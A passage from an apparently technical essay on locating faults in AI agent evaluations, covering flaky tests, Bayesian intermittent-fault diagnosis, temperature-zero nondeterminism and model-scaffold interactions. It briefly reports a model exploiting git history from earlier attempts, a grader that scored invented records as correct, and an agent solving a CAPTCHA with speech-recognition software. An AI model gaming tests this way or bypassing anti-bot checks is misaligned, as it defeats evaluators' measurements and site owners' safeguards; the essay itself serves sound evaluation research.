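Morán and colleagues knew from the start that the test they diagnosed with FlakyLoc could pass, because it had passed on the tester's computer. Many AI evaluations lack this advantage. If a capability test has never passed with any model or scaffold, the matrix contains only failures, and Ochiai just ranks the versions by how often the evaluator used them.

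### What the ideal case assumes

The ideal diagnosis depends on the assumptions that the substitutes work, failures repeat, the parts fail independently of one another, and the list of parts is complete.

An evaluator who compares the original run with a probe assumes that nothing else changed. Breese and Heckerman call this "causal persistence". For example, fixing a network connection shouldn't change how the printer icon responds to that connection. With an agent, the outcome can change even when every part stays the same, so a probe can pass without removing a fault.

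The assumption of independence can fail because the parts affect one another. The τ-bench grader that Chen studied works out the correct result by resetting the customer database and carrying out the reference actions in it, and it never restores the agent's version. The first score is correct, but Chen's harness scored each run again after the session, when the database held the reference solution's result. Of 4,320 runs, 4,194 passed the database check. When Chen replayed the recorded actions in a clean database, only 2,883 passed, the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent had the highest score. The environment was sound until the grader altered it, so neither the environment column nor the grader column describes the fault on its own.

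Runs can also contaminate one another. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history from earlier attempts. A probe that starts in a used environment could pass for the same reason, so every probe needs a clean copy of the environment. Models and scaffolds can also interact even when neither is broken. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of scaffolds depends on the model and the task.

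The last assumption is that the five columns cover every possible cause. Breese and Heckerman cover unlisted causes with an "all other" fault, which a service call can repair at a fixed price, but an evaluator has no such service to call. When the evidence can't distinguish between the plausible causes, Jarmak recommends recording the verdict as unresolved and noting the missing observation that would have distinguished them.

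## What changes when failures are random?

The ideal diagnosis assumed that a faulty part makes every run that uses it fail. This is often untrue of ordinary software. *A Survey of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2022) describes a test from PySyft, a machine-learning library, that loads 10,000 data points and fails unless this takes less than a second. The test can therefore fail on a slow machine even when the code has no bug, and the developers removed it because it was so unreliable. In one survey of developers, 59% dealt with flaky tests like this at least once a month.

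*What Made This Test Flake?* (Habchi, Haben and colleagues, 2022) cites Google figures showing that about 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree, and that flakiness accounted for more than 90% of switches between passing and failing. A Google programmer who saw a test start to fail would therefore probably have been wrong to blame the latest code change.

### How much does one flaky test change the ranking?

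SBFL formulas can include a flaky test by counting it as part failure and part pass. Suppose test t3 of the character counter, which passed before, fails half the time on a busy machine. It then counts as half a failure and half a pass, bringing the totals to 3.5 failures and 1.5 passes. The faulty statement c5 never ran in t3, yet its Ochiai score falls from 0.82 to 0.76 and it drops from joint third place to joint sixth. The healthy statements c1, c6 and c8 now rank above it because they did run in t3. Tarantula still gives c5 the maximum score of 1, since no passing test ran it.

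In *Simulating the Effect of Test Flakiness on Fault Localization Effectiveness*, Vancsics, Gergely and Beszédes used fractional counts like these on 28 real bugs in Mockito, a Java library. For each bug, they made one test at a time increasingly flaky, until it passed and failed equally often. On these bugs, Tarantula was more fragile than Ochiai or a third formula, DStar, which gives a component the score *f*²/(*p* + *F* − *f*). With one test at fifty-fifty, Tarantula at least doubled the rank of the faulty code (from 5th to 10th, say) in about 18% of cases. Ochiai and DStar kept the rank within 25% of the original in about 82% of cases and occasionally improved it. The researchers suspect that Tarantula is more fragile because it also counts the passing tests that didn't run a component, but they left this for later work.

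One flaky test at a time is a mild disturbance. In *On the Impact of Flaky Tests in Automated Program Repair*, Qin, Wang and colleagues instead restored the real flaky tests that the maintainers of Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, had disabled. These were only about 0.3% of all tests, but the Ochiai ranking got worse for 90 of 387 bugs and better for none. A repair tool that relies on such rankings, and on the tests to check its repairs, went from 42 correct repairs to 17.

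When Qin and colleagues fixed the operating system and Java version, about 98% of these tests gave the same result ten times in a row, so most were not really random. Ten runs can miss rare failures, though, since a test that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten. On one operating system, 2,598 of the 3,940 tests always passed with the older Java version, but only 1,399 did with the newer one. The cause of the apparent randomness was often a setting that nobody had recorded, much like the screen size that Morán and colleagues found with FlakyLoc.

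### Using SBFL to find flaky code

*Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (Gruber and Fraser, 2023) adapts the method to search for the code that makes a test flaky. It replaces failing tests with flaky ones and passing tests with stable ones in the formulas, so a statement looks suspicious if flaky tests run it and stable tests don't.

A flaky test may run different lines each time. Gruber and Fraser found this in 80.3% of the flaky tests they studied, compared with 11.9% of the stable ones. In their example, a function draws a random number and returns either "Big number" or "Small number", and the test passes only if it gets "Small number". Ordinary SBFL marks whichever return line happened to run as suspicious, so its ranking changes from one run to the next. But both return lines come after the random draw, so neither can have caused the randomness. Gruber and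 Fraser therefore count a statement as used by a flaky test only if every run of that test reached it.

One study applied spectrum-based fault localisation (SBFL) to 101 flaky tests from 48 Python projects. It ranked the responsible statement in the top ten for 55.6% of the tests. The method needs both passing and failing runs of the flaky test, and it works less well when the result depends on the order in which the tests run. Habchi and colleagues ranked whole classes, rather than statements, in five Java projects by combining SBFL with data on each class's size and history. The responsible class came first in 26% of cases and in the top five in 47%.

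### When faulty parts sometimes work

These methods look for the source of the randomness. An evaluator more often needs to diagnose a fault despite it, which requires a calculation that doesn't rule out a component after a single passing run.

In *A New Bayesian Approach to Multiple Intermittent Fault Diagnosis*, Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund describe Barinel, a program that diagnoses intermittent faults. Each faulty component has a probability *g* of behaving correctly when a run uses it. A *g* of 0 means the component always causes a failure. An intermittent fault, such as that of a worn copier roller that occasionally slips and jams the paper, has a *g* above 0.

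Suppose a component has a 50% chance of being faulty, and everything else in the run works. If the component passes *n* times in a row, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is faulty anyway:

P(faulty after *n* passes) = *g*ⁿ / (1 + *g*ⁿ)

| *g* | After 1 pass | After 3 passes | After 10 passes | Passes needed to get below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 5 |
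| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 28 |

This weakens the probes from the previous section. With five equally suspect parts, the probability that the fault is in the environment or the grader is 40%. If a fault always causes a failure, one successful replay of the reference solution lowers this probability to zero. If *g* is 0.7 for every part, one success lowers it only to 32%, and the information gain of the replay falls from 0.97 bits to 0.18. Ten successes in a row would lower the probability to about 2%.

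When several components are faulty, a run passes only if every faulty component it uses happens to behave. Barinel assumes that they do so independently, so it multiplies their values of *g*. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, in *Spectrum-based Multiple Fault Localization*, illustrate this with three components and four runs:

| Run | c1 | c2 | c3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Fail |
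| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Fail |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Pass |

If faults always cause failures, these results contradict each other. Run 3 used only c1 and failed, so c1 must be faulty, but c1 also ran in run 4, which passed. If faults are intermittent, c1 can be faulty and still have worked correctly in run 4. Run 2 failed without using c1, so c2 or c3 must be faulty as well.

To choose between c2 and c3, Barinel finds the values of *g* that make the observed results most probable under each explanation. If c1 and c2 are faulty, the best values are 0.5 for c1 and 0 for c2, and the four results have a probability of 0.25. If c1 and c3 are faulty, the best Barinel can do is 0.037, partly because both would have to behave in run 4. If the two pairs were equally likely at the start, c1 and c2 now have a probability of 87%. (The paper gives 84%, because its values of *g* are not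 quite the best-fitting ones.)

Real values of *g* vary widely. Across the ten programs on which Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues tested SEQUOIA, the average *g* ranged from 0.11 for gzip to 0.77 for tcas, where SEQUOIA did worst. The failure rates in the 2007 experiment on the Siemens programs correspond to a *g* between 0.80 and 0.99. In the simulations by Abreu and colleagues, faults with a high *g* took many more runs to find, because a faulty component that nearly always works appears to have no fault.

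### Why do models vary even at temperature zero?

Barinel still assumes that a run with no faulty component passes. A language model breaks this assumption too, because it can fail a task it usually completes. Evaluators can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable token, but in practice its output for the same input often still varies.

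One reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a number format that many models use. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 gives about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first. If the 1 comes earlier, rounding removes each small number and the total is 1.

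The order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is. A server handles requests from several users in one batch, and the batch size affects how the hardware splits up its sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes varying batch sizes as the largest source of this kind of randomness. The finding comes from Thinking Machines Lab. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that the load on the server "nondeterministically varies", and the batch size varies with it.

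Such small differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on. Yuan and colleagues ran several models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across them. The variation disappeared with a more precise number format.

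An evaluator who runs the model on their own machines can remove much of this randomness. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, reports that Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers from 1,000 runs at temperature zero, and only one after changing the software so that batch size no longer affected the output. LMSYS added a similar mode to its own software, but the software runs about 34% slower on average in that mode. Most evaluators of commercial models can't do this because they don't control the servers.

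The verdict can also change between runs, which matters more than a change in wording. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, includes pairs of test runs whose first attempts should have been identical. At temperature zero, 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail with one model, and 12.7% of 820 with another. These rates are close to the 13% that Liu and Han found when they reran coding agents without changing anything.

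The largest measurement comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs. Within a single setup, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation in any setup.

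Results on individual tasks varied much more than the overall scores. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model run in the R2E-Gym scaffold, had on average a 52.9% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts and a 15.5% chance of solving it all five times. So five attempts at a task gave a mix of passes and failures about 37% of the time. For Devstral-2, a stronger model run in a simpler scaffold, the figure was 27%.

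Setting the temperature to zero can also change the ability under test. In the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, a much bigger difference than chance would explain. An evaluator who chose zero to make failures easier to diagnose would have created an elicitation failure. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, points out that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero.

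A language model used as a grader adds its own randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two older OpenAI models judge the same answers repeatedly. Even at temperature zero, the flip rate (how often a judge's verdict changed between trials) was 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

The rule that Gruber and Fraser used to find flaky code is also unreliable here because of this randomness. They looked for the fault before the point where runs start to differ. Bjarnason and colleagues found that agent runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, so the rule would often place the fault at the start of a run, even if a grader at the end caused the failure.

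### One pass rate, two unknowns

Suppose an evaluator runs the same test many times and it passes 35% of the time. The model may be unreliable, the harness may be, or both. If the harness breaks a share *b* of the runs, and the model solves a share *p* of the rest, then

Pass rate = *p* × (1 − *b*)

Very different values of *p* and *b* give the same pass rate:

| Share of unbroken runs the model solves (*p*) | Share of runs the harness breaks (*b*) | Pass rate |
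|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

More reruns would measure the 35% more precisely but couldn't show which row of the table is correct. If the runs are independent and the pass rate is *q*, the probability of a particular sequence with *k* passes in *n* runs is *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Since *p* and *b* affect this probability only through *q*, it is the same for every row.

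The model and the harness still form an ambiguity group when failures are random. In Barinel's terms, the model behaves correctly with probability *p* and the harness with probability 1 − *b*. Both are in every run, so the distribution of results depends only on the product *p*(1 − *b*).

Reruns do limit *p* and *b*. Because *b* can't be negative, *p* must be at least 0.35, and because *p* can't exceed 1, *b* must be at most 0.65. The lower limit on *p* fails if the grader sometimes accepts wrong work. If it passes 10% of the model's failed attempts and the harness never breaks a run, a pass rate of 35% means *p* is only 0.28.

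To separate *p* from *b*, the evaluator needs runs that use the harness without the model, which replaying the reference solution provides. If 6 of 20 replays fail, the estimate of *b* is 0.3, with a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.52. Even if the pass rate were known to be exactly 0.35, *p* could range from 0.41 to 0.73 across that interval.

The pass rate is an estimate. If it comes from 7 passes in 20 runs, a standard approximation for ratios gives a 95% interval for *p* from about 0.26 to 0.97, which is too wide to be of much use. With 200 replays and 200 model runs in the same proportions, the interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.62. Replays are usually cheap because they use no model, but 200 agent runs of a single task can be expensive.

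The replays may also measure the wrong *b*. They bypass the scaffold, so they can't detect a scaffold that occasionally loses a command. They are also usually shorter than the agent's runs. If the environment has a 1% chance of crashing each minute, a crash will end about 2% of two-minute replays but 45% of hour-long agent runs. The evaluator could reduce this error by making the replay as long as a typical agent run, for instance by adding pauses, though an idle machine may crash less often than a busy one.

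Even if the value of *b* is correct, *p* describes only the runs that the harness didn't break, and these may not be typical. If a time limit mostly cuts off slow, careful attempts that would have succeeded, the remaining runs will make the model look worse than it is.

### What do zero passes rule out?

In tests of dangerous abilities, the result that matters most is often a row of failures with no passes. If the true pass rate is *q*, the probability of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit:

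Upper limit on the pass rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For larger numbers of runs this is close to 3/*n*. It limits only the pass rate, however. To get a limit on *p*, the evaluator has to divide by 1 − *b*:

| Runs, all failed | Limit on the pass rate | Limit on *p* if *b* = 0.3 | Limit on *p* if *b* = 0.5 | Limit on *p* if *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 64% | 90% | None |
| 10 | 26% | 37% | 52% | None |
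| 20 | 14% | 20% | 28% | None |
| 60 | 5% | 7% | 10% | 49% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.4% | 2% | 10% |

Ten failures therefore can't rule out a model that would succeed one time in four. If the harness breaks half the runs, ten failures can't rule out a model that would succeed half the time in a working harness. If the harness breaks every run, *p* can have any value, however many times the test fails.

Even an upper limit of 5% on the success rate may not be reassuring. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts, so a person who can easily retry many times and recognise a success could still use the model.

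### Harness faults that break many runs at once

All of these limits assume that runs fail independently, but software tests often don't. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) studied 810 flaky tests from Java projects whose full test suites other researchers had run 10,000 times each. They grouped tests that tended to fail in the same runs and found that 75% of the flaky tests belonged to such a group, with an average of 13.5 tests per group. The main causes were network problems and unstable outside services, which can affect many tests at once.

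Parry and colleagues criticise earlier simulations of flaky tests, including those used to study fault localisation, for ignoring that flaky tests can fail together. The objection applies to the Mockito experiment, which made only one test flaky at a time. If a network failure makes a dozen tests fail together, SBFL will count a dozen failures and raise the score of whatever code those tests share.

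AI evaluations can fail together in the same way, because many runs may share a machine, a network connection or a model provider. Suppose a harness fault has a 30% chance of ruining a whole session, and otherwise the model solves the task half the time. The long-run pass rate is 35%, just as if the harness broke each run separately. But the chance of seeing no passes in 20 runs depends heavily on how the evaluator schedules them:

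| How the evaluator schedules 20 runs | Chance that all 20 fail |
|---|---|
| One run in each of 20 sessions | 0.02% |
| Five runs in each of 4 sessions | 1.1% |
| All 20 runs in one session | 30% |

With all 20 runs in one session, the evaluator would report an upper limit of 14%, and in 30% of such sessions this would be wrong by a wide margin. The effective sample size is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs in each session and *r* is the correlation between two runs in the same session. Here *r* is about 0.23, so 20 runs in one session estimate the pass rate about as precisely as four independent runs, while four sessions of five runs each estimate it about as precisely as ten.

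The evaluator can spread the runs over different days and machines, and replay the reference solution in each session. If the replays fail in the same sessions as the model, the harness is the likely cause. Replays from a different day could miss the fault.

Removing shared causes before the test also helps. The Terminal-Bench developers did this for version 4.0 by running the tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, then setting limits that didn't affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than the previous one.

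Spreading the runs across sessions doesn't help if the fault is in the task itself, because every session will contain it. *Benchmarks as Software* found such defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points.

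## What if the fault lies in the pairing of model and scaffold?

SBFL scores each component separately, so it suits faults confined to one component. Some agent failures depend instead on the pairing of model and scaffold. One model may do well in the first of two scaffolds and badly in the second, while another model does the reverse, so neither scaffold alone explains the failures.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case. The model Kimi K3 had to move some text to the left in an image, using the image editor GIMP from the command line. In both scaffolds, PI and openJiuwen, it sent GIMP a script that lacked the command to quit, so GIMP kept waiting for more input. PI sets no default time limit on commands and Kimi hadn't set one either, so the command never returned, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file. In openJiuwen, the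 command timed out after 300 seconds and the model received an error. Kimi then identified the missing command, found that the hung command had luckily already written the image, checked it, and passed after 11 minutes.

A change to either the model or the scaffold would probably have prevented the failure. PI could have a default time limit for commands, or the model could set its own. GPT-6 Astra sets one on more than half of its commands in PI, which was its best scaffold on two of the three benchmarks in the study.

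*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) looks at faults of this kind in bug reports for agent software. It defines them as bugs that occur only when a particular reply from the model triggers an abnormal reaction in the surrounding code. Users often ask for a safeguard in the scaffold, while developers may blame the model. In some cases, changing either one would fix the problem.

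### Measuring the pairing

Evaluators can detect these effects with a crossed comparison, which runs several models through several scaffolds in every combination on the same tasks. Take an invented case with two models, two scaffolds and 100 runs of each pairing. The cells give the percentage of runs that finish properly:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 75 |
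| Model B | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Average | 75 | 75 | 75 |

If an unfinished run counts as a failure, there are 100 failures and 300 passes. Each model and each scaffold appears in 50 failures and 150 passes, so all four get a Tarantula score of 0.5 and an Ochiai score of 0.35. More runs at the same rates would not break the tie.

Zhang and colleagues, in *When Agents Fail*, use a measure that picks up the pattern. The interaction residual is the difference between a pairing's result and what the averages predict for it:

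Residual = pairing's rate − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

For model A in scaffold 1, this is 90 − 75 − 75 + 75, or +15. In scaffold 2 it is −15. The values for model B have the opposite signs.

An evaluator could also break the tie by giving each pairing its own column in the activity matrix. Model A with scaffold 2 would then have an Ochiai score of 0.4, and model A with scaffold 1 a score of 0.1. But if all pairings have the same number of runs, this only ranks them by failure rate. A weak model in a poor scaffold would rank first even if combining them caused no extra failures. The residual avoids this by subtracting the separate effects of the model and the scaffold.

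Real results can look much like the invented table. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57.1% in the scaffold OpenHands and 30.2% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49.2% in OpenHands and 60.3% in PI. The residuals are plus or minus 9.5 points. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task and didn't measure how much the results vary between runs. If the four scores are treated as independent, the 38-point change in the gap between the models is about three times its standard error. That would be convincing if the comparison had been chosen in advance, but Li and colleagues chose it for its clear reversal from the 60 two-by-two comparisons that their five models and four main scaffolds allow on this benchmark, so the true effect may well be smaller.

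A residual can appear even when the same scaffold does better with both models. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The scaffold epam-ai-run solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet. Its lead shrank by 44 tasks, or 8.8 percentage points, which gives residuals of 2.2 points. The newer model may have left less room for a scaffold to help. The paper also reports two cases in which the order of the scaffolds reversed.

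The size of a residual also depends on which other models and scaffolds are in the table, because every entry affects the averages. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models in seven scaffolds. Leaving out one model, Qwen3.8, lowered the residual for GLM-5.3-Flash in the scaffold Goose from +4.6 to +1.9 points.

### Finishing a run is different from doing the task

Zhang and colleagues crossed four scaffolds (DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi CLI and Codex CLI) with four core models on six benchmarks. Including some extra reference systems and a stress test, they made 52,168 runs. One core model couldn't handle images and missed two benchmarks, so the residuals cover only the other three models, with 35,472 runs.

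They distinguish valid completion from task success. A run is a valid completion if it ends normally and leaves output the grader can read. Task success is the benchmark's own score. A run can therefore be a valid completion with a wrong answer, or crash after earning credit.

The residuals are for valid completion, in percentage points averaged over the six benchmarks:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
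|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | −1.2 | +7.9 | −3.4 | −3.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 | −5.1 | −3.7 | +8.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +6.3 | −4.2 | −5.3 | +3.2 |

The 95% interval excludes zero for ten of the twelve pairings. Kimi with Codex CLI is one of the exceptions, but its residual of +0.1 is misleading because residuals of −17.6 on the software-repair tasks and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over very long contexts, mostly cancelled out. So even attributing a fault to the pairing may be too coarse, because a model and scaffold can work well together on one kind of task and poorly on another.

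Task success varied even more. MiniMax averaged 63% on the software-repair tasks in OpenCode but 31% in Codex CLI. On LOCA-Bench, it averaged 21.0% in OpenCode and 87.0% in Codex CLI. An evaluator who had tried only OpenCode on LOCA-Bench could easily have concluded that MiniMax was bad at long-context planning.

Checking only for valid completion can miss a bad pairing of model and scaffold. On ClawMark, a test of simulated office work spread over several days, all of Kimi's runs in Codex CLI finished cleanly, but their average score was only 12.0 out of 100. In OpenCode, 88% finished cleanly and the average was 70.4. In DeepAgents, barely half did, yet the average was still 58.7.

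The crossed comparison located the problem but didn't explain it, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause in the logs. In 40.5% of the runs in Pi CLI, which scored as badly as Codex CLI, Kimi's reasoning included a planned action but the reply contained neither an action nor any text. The same happened in 6.8% of the runs in Codex CLI, and they identified no cases in the other two scaffolds. Within a scaffold, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the rest, so the missing actions can't account for a gap of 58 points.

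### When the scaffold does the work

A scaffold can also hide a weakness by doing the hard part itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from a data service that deliberately returns errors, duplicates and misleading totals. They compared three levels of help:

- **L0:** The scaffold retries after errors, fetches every page, removes duplicates and submits the result. The model fills in a few blanks.
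- **L1:** The scaffold does the mechanical work, but the model decides whether to retry or skip a page after an error.
- **L2:** The model does everything, including writing out the cleaned records and submitting them.

At L0, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. At L2, with a grader that compared the submission with the true records, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, and Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored 0.

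Both changes were necessary. The original grader checked the format and the agent's own account of its work, and gave invented records the same score as correct ones, 0.987. Replacing only the grader didn't help, because at L0 the scaffold submitted identical records with all seven models.

L1 should have isolated one decision, but no model chose to skip in 120 runs, so L1 couldn't distinguish between the models. This makes the zeros at L2 hard to interpret. A weak model may have mishandled the errors, or it may have handled them well and then failed to copy out a long list of records.

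L0 is misleading for SBFL because the activity matrix marks the model as used even though the model made none of the decisions being tested. The evaluator can learn almost nothing about the model from a pass or a failure at L0.

To avoid this, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose listing the decisions a benchmark claims to measure, then checking that the scaffold leaves all of them to the model. If the scaffold makes any of them, they recommend either returning those decisions to the model or attributing the score to the whole system. They add that the model must have a real choice between options with different consequences, a condition L1 failed.

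### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, changing the harness (roughly, the scaffold) often affects scores more than switching between models of similar ability. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. The six leading models in the standard scaffold were only 4.9 points apart.

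They also ran an experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per task. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose the models because they were close together on a leaderboard, and built the scaffolds to range from bare to elaborate, so a large ratio is roughly what we should expect. They don't claim that 7.8 applies elsewhere.

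The evidence that particular models and scaffolds clash is weaker still. Six of nine comparisons of two models across two scaffolds are reported as reversals, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one run in 200. Every model improved with every step up in scaffold, and the largest residual I can calculate from the table is 2.3 points. These results are good evidence only that some scaffolds are better than others.

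Shi and colleagues got almost the opposite result from eight models on 54 benchmarks. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. But their models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while all four scaffolds were working products. Each model also ran in only two scaffolds, its own vendor's and Terminus-2, which all the models shared.

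Both ratios can be right. The scaffold will matter more when a study compares similar models in very different scaffolds, and the model will matter more when it compares very different models in decent ones. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved the pass rate by at most 8 points, while the number of tokens differed 40-fold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a much larger effect, a fall from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a single figure to decide in advance how much blame to assign to the scaffold.

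The kinds of failure may be more informative. Shi and colleagues had a language model label 6,028 failed runs by three leading models on hard tasks. Wrong factual answers, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests were the most common problems in both Terminus-2 and the vendors' scaffolds. The researchers interpret this as a persistent gap in capability, which is reasonable if the same weakness remains when the scaffold changes.

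I put only moderate weight on it. The labelling model agreed only moderately with human labels (a kappa of 0.51), and a label such as "wrong answer" records how a run ended but not the cause. An agent may give a wrong answer simply because it can't search the web. On the 82 tasks of Harbor-Index, the curated set the team built from these benchmarks, agents timed out without an answer in 42% of runs in Terminus-2 and 26% in the other scaffolds. Terminus-2 has no built-in image or web tools. Shi and colleagues warn against blaming every failure on the model.

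### Is using a scaffold part of the ability?

Suppose a model fails in PI because it never sets a time limit. Is that a missing ability or an elicitation failure?

There is a good case for calling it a missing ability, because agents are always used with a scaffold and a competent programmer knows that commands can hang. Zhang and colleagues treat "harness-use capability" as something developers should train, so that a model can cope with unfamiliar tools and error messages. On this view, a model that works in only one scaffold is less capable than one that works in four, even if their best scores are equal.

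The opposing argument is that a test of image editing should measure image editing, and Kimi edited the image once openJiuwen returned an error. The argument is stronger for a dangerous ability, because someone who wants to misuse a model can pick the scaffold that suits it. In the invented table, both models average 75, but a user who picks the right scaffold gets 90 from either.

Li and colleagues describe a case in which a small difference between scaffolds decided whether a model completed a task. GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA in three scaffolds and each time stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two of the scaffolds ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent a message telling the model to continue. After a second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the puzzle and completed the task. The two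 zeros are therefore not evidence that the model was unable to get past a CAPTCHA, and stopping to ask the user may have been the better behaviour.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses nine benchmarks and finds that their rankings are much more reliable for complete systems of model plus scaffold than for models alone. On a scale where 1 means that a ranking reflects only lasting differences and 0 means that it reflects none, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for systems and between 0.15 and 0.84 for models. Both estimates use the same data, but a good fit between a model and a scaffold counts as a real advantage when ranking systems and as noise when ranking models.

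More tasks won't remove that noise. If *V* is the variance between models, *W* is the variance due to pairings and there are *s* scaffolds, then even with unlimited tasks the reliability of the model ranking can't exceed

*V* / (*V* + *W*/*s*)

On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, unlimited tasks would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153. By the same formula, doubling the number of scaffolds would raise the limit to about 0.27. These estimates are rough, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Even when the overall ranking is stable, a particular model's result can depend heavily on the scaffold. CORE-Bench Hard had the most consistent rankings across scaffolds of the nine benchmarks, yet Claude Opus 4.5 fell behind an older model there in one scaffold and nearly doubled its score in another.

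I think the evaluator has to decide before running the test whether a failure caused by the pairing counts. If the claim is about a product, the failure in PI counts because the scaffold is part of the product. If the claim is that a model can't do something, a failure that disappears in another reasonable scaffold shouldn't count.

### How software testers look for faulty combinations

The six FlakyLoc runs included every pair of settings at least once. Software testers call this pairwise testing and use it to catch faults that occur only when two settings are combined, like the button that disappeared only in Chrome at one screen size.

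Covering a faulty pair makes a run fail without showing which pair was responsible. Take two models, two scaffolds and two prompts:

| Run | Model | Scaffold | Prompt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | Short | Pass |
| 2 | A | 2 | Long | Fail |
| 3 | B | 1 | Long | Pass |
| 4 | B | 2 | Short | Pass |

These four runs cover every pair once. Model A, scaffold 2 and the long prompt each took part in one failure and one pass, so SBFL gives them the same score. If the fault lies in one pair that always causes a failure, there are three candidates: A with scaffold 2, A with the long prompt, and scaffold 2 with the long prompt. A fifth run could use model A, scaffold 2 and the short prompt. If it fails, the fault is in A with scaffold 2. If it passes, a sixth run with model A, scaffold 1 and the long prompt would show which of the other two pairs is at fault.

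Testers can also plan for this in advance by using a locating array, a set of tests in which each possible faulty combination would make a different set of tests fail. The pattern of failures then identifies the faulty combination. *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing* (2018) extends the idea to systems where some settings can't be used together. Agent tests need this extension because some scaffolds accept only certain models.

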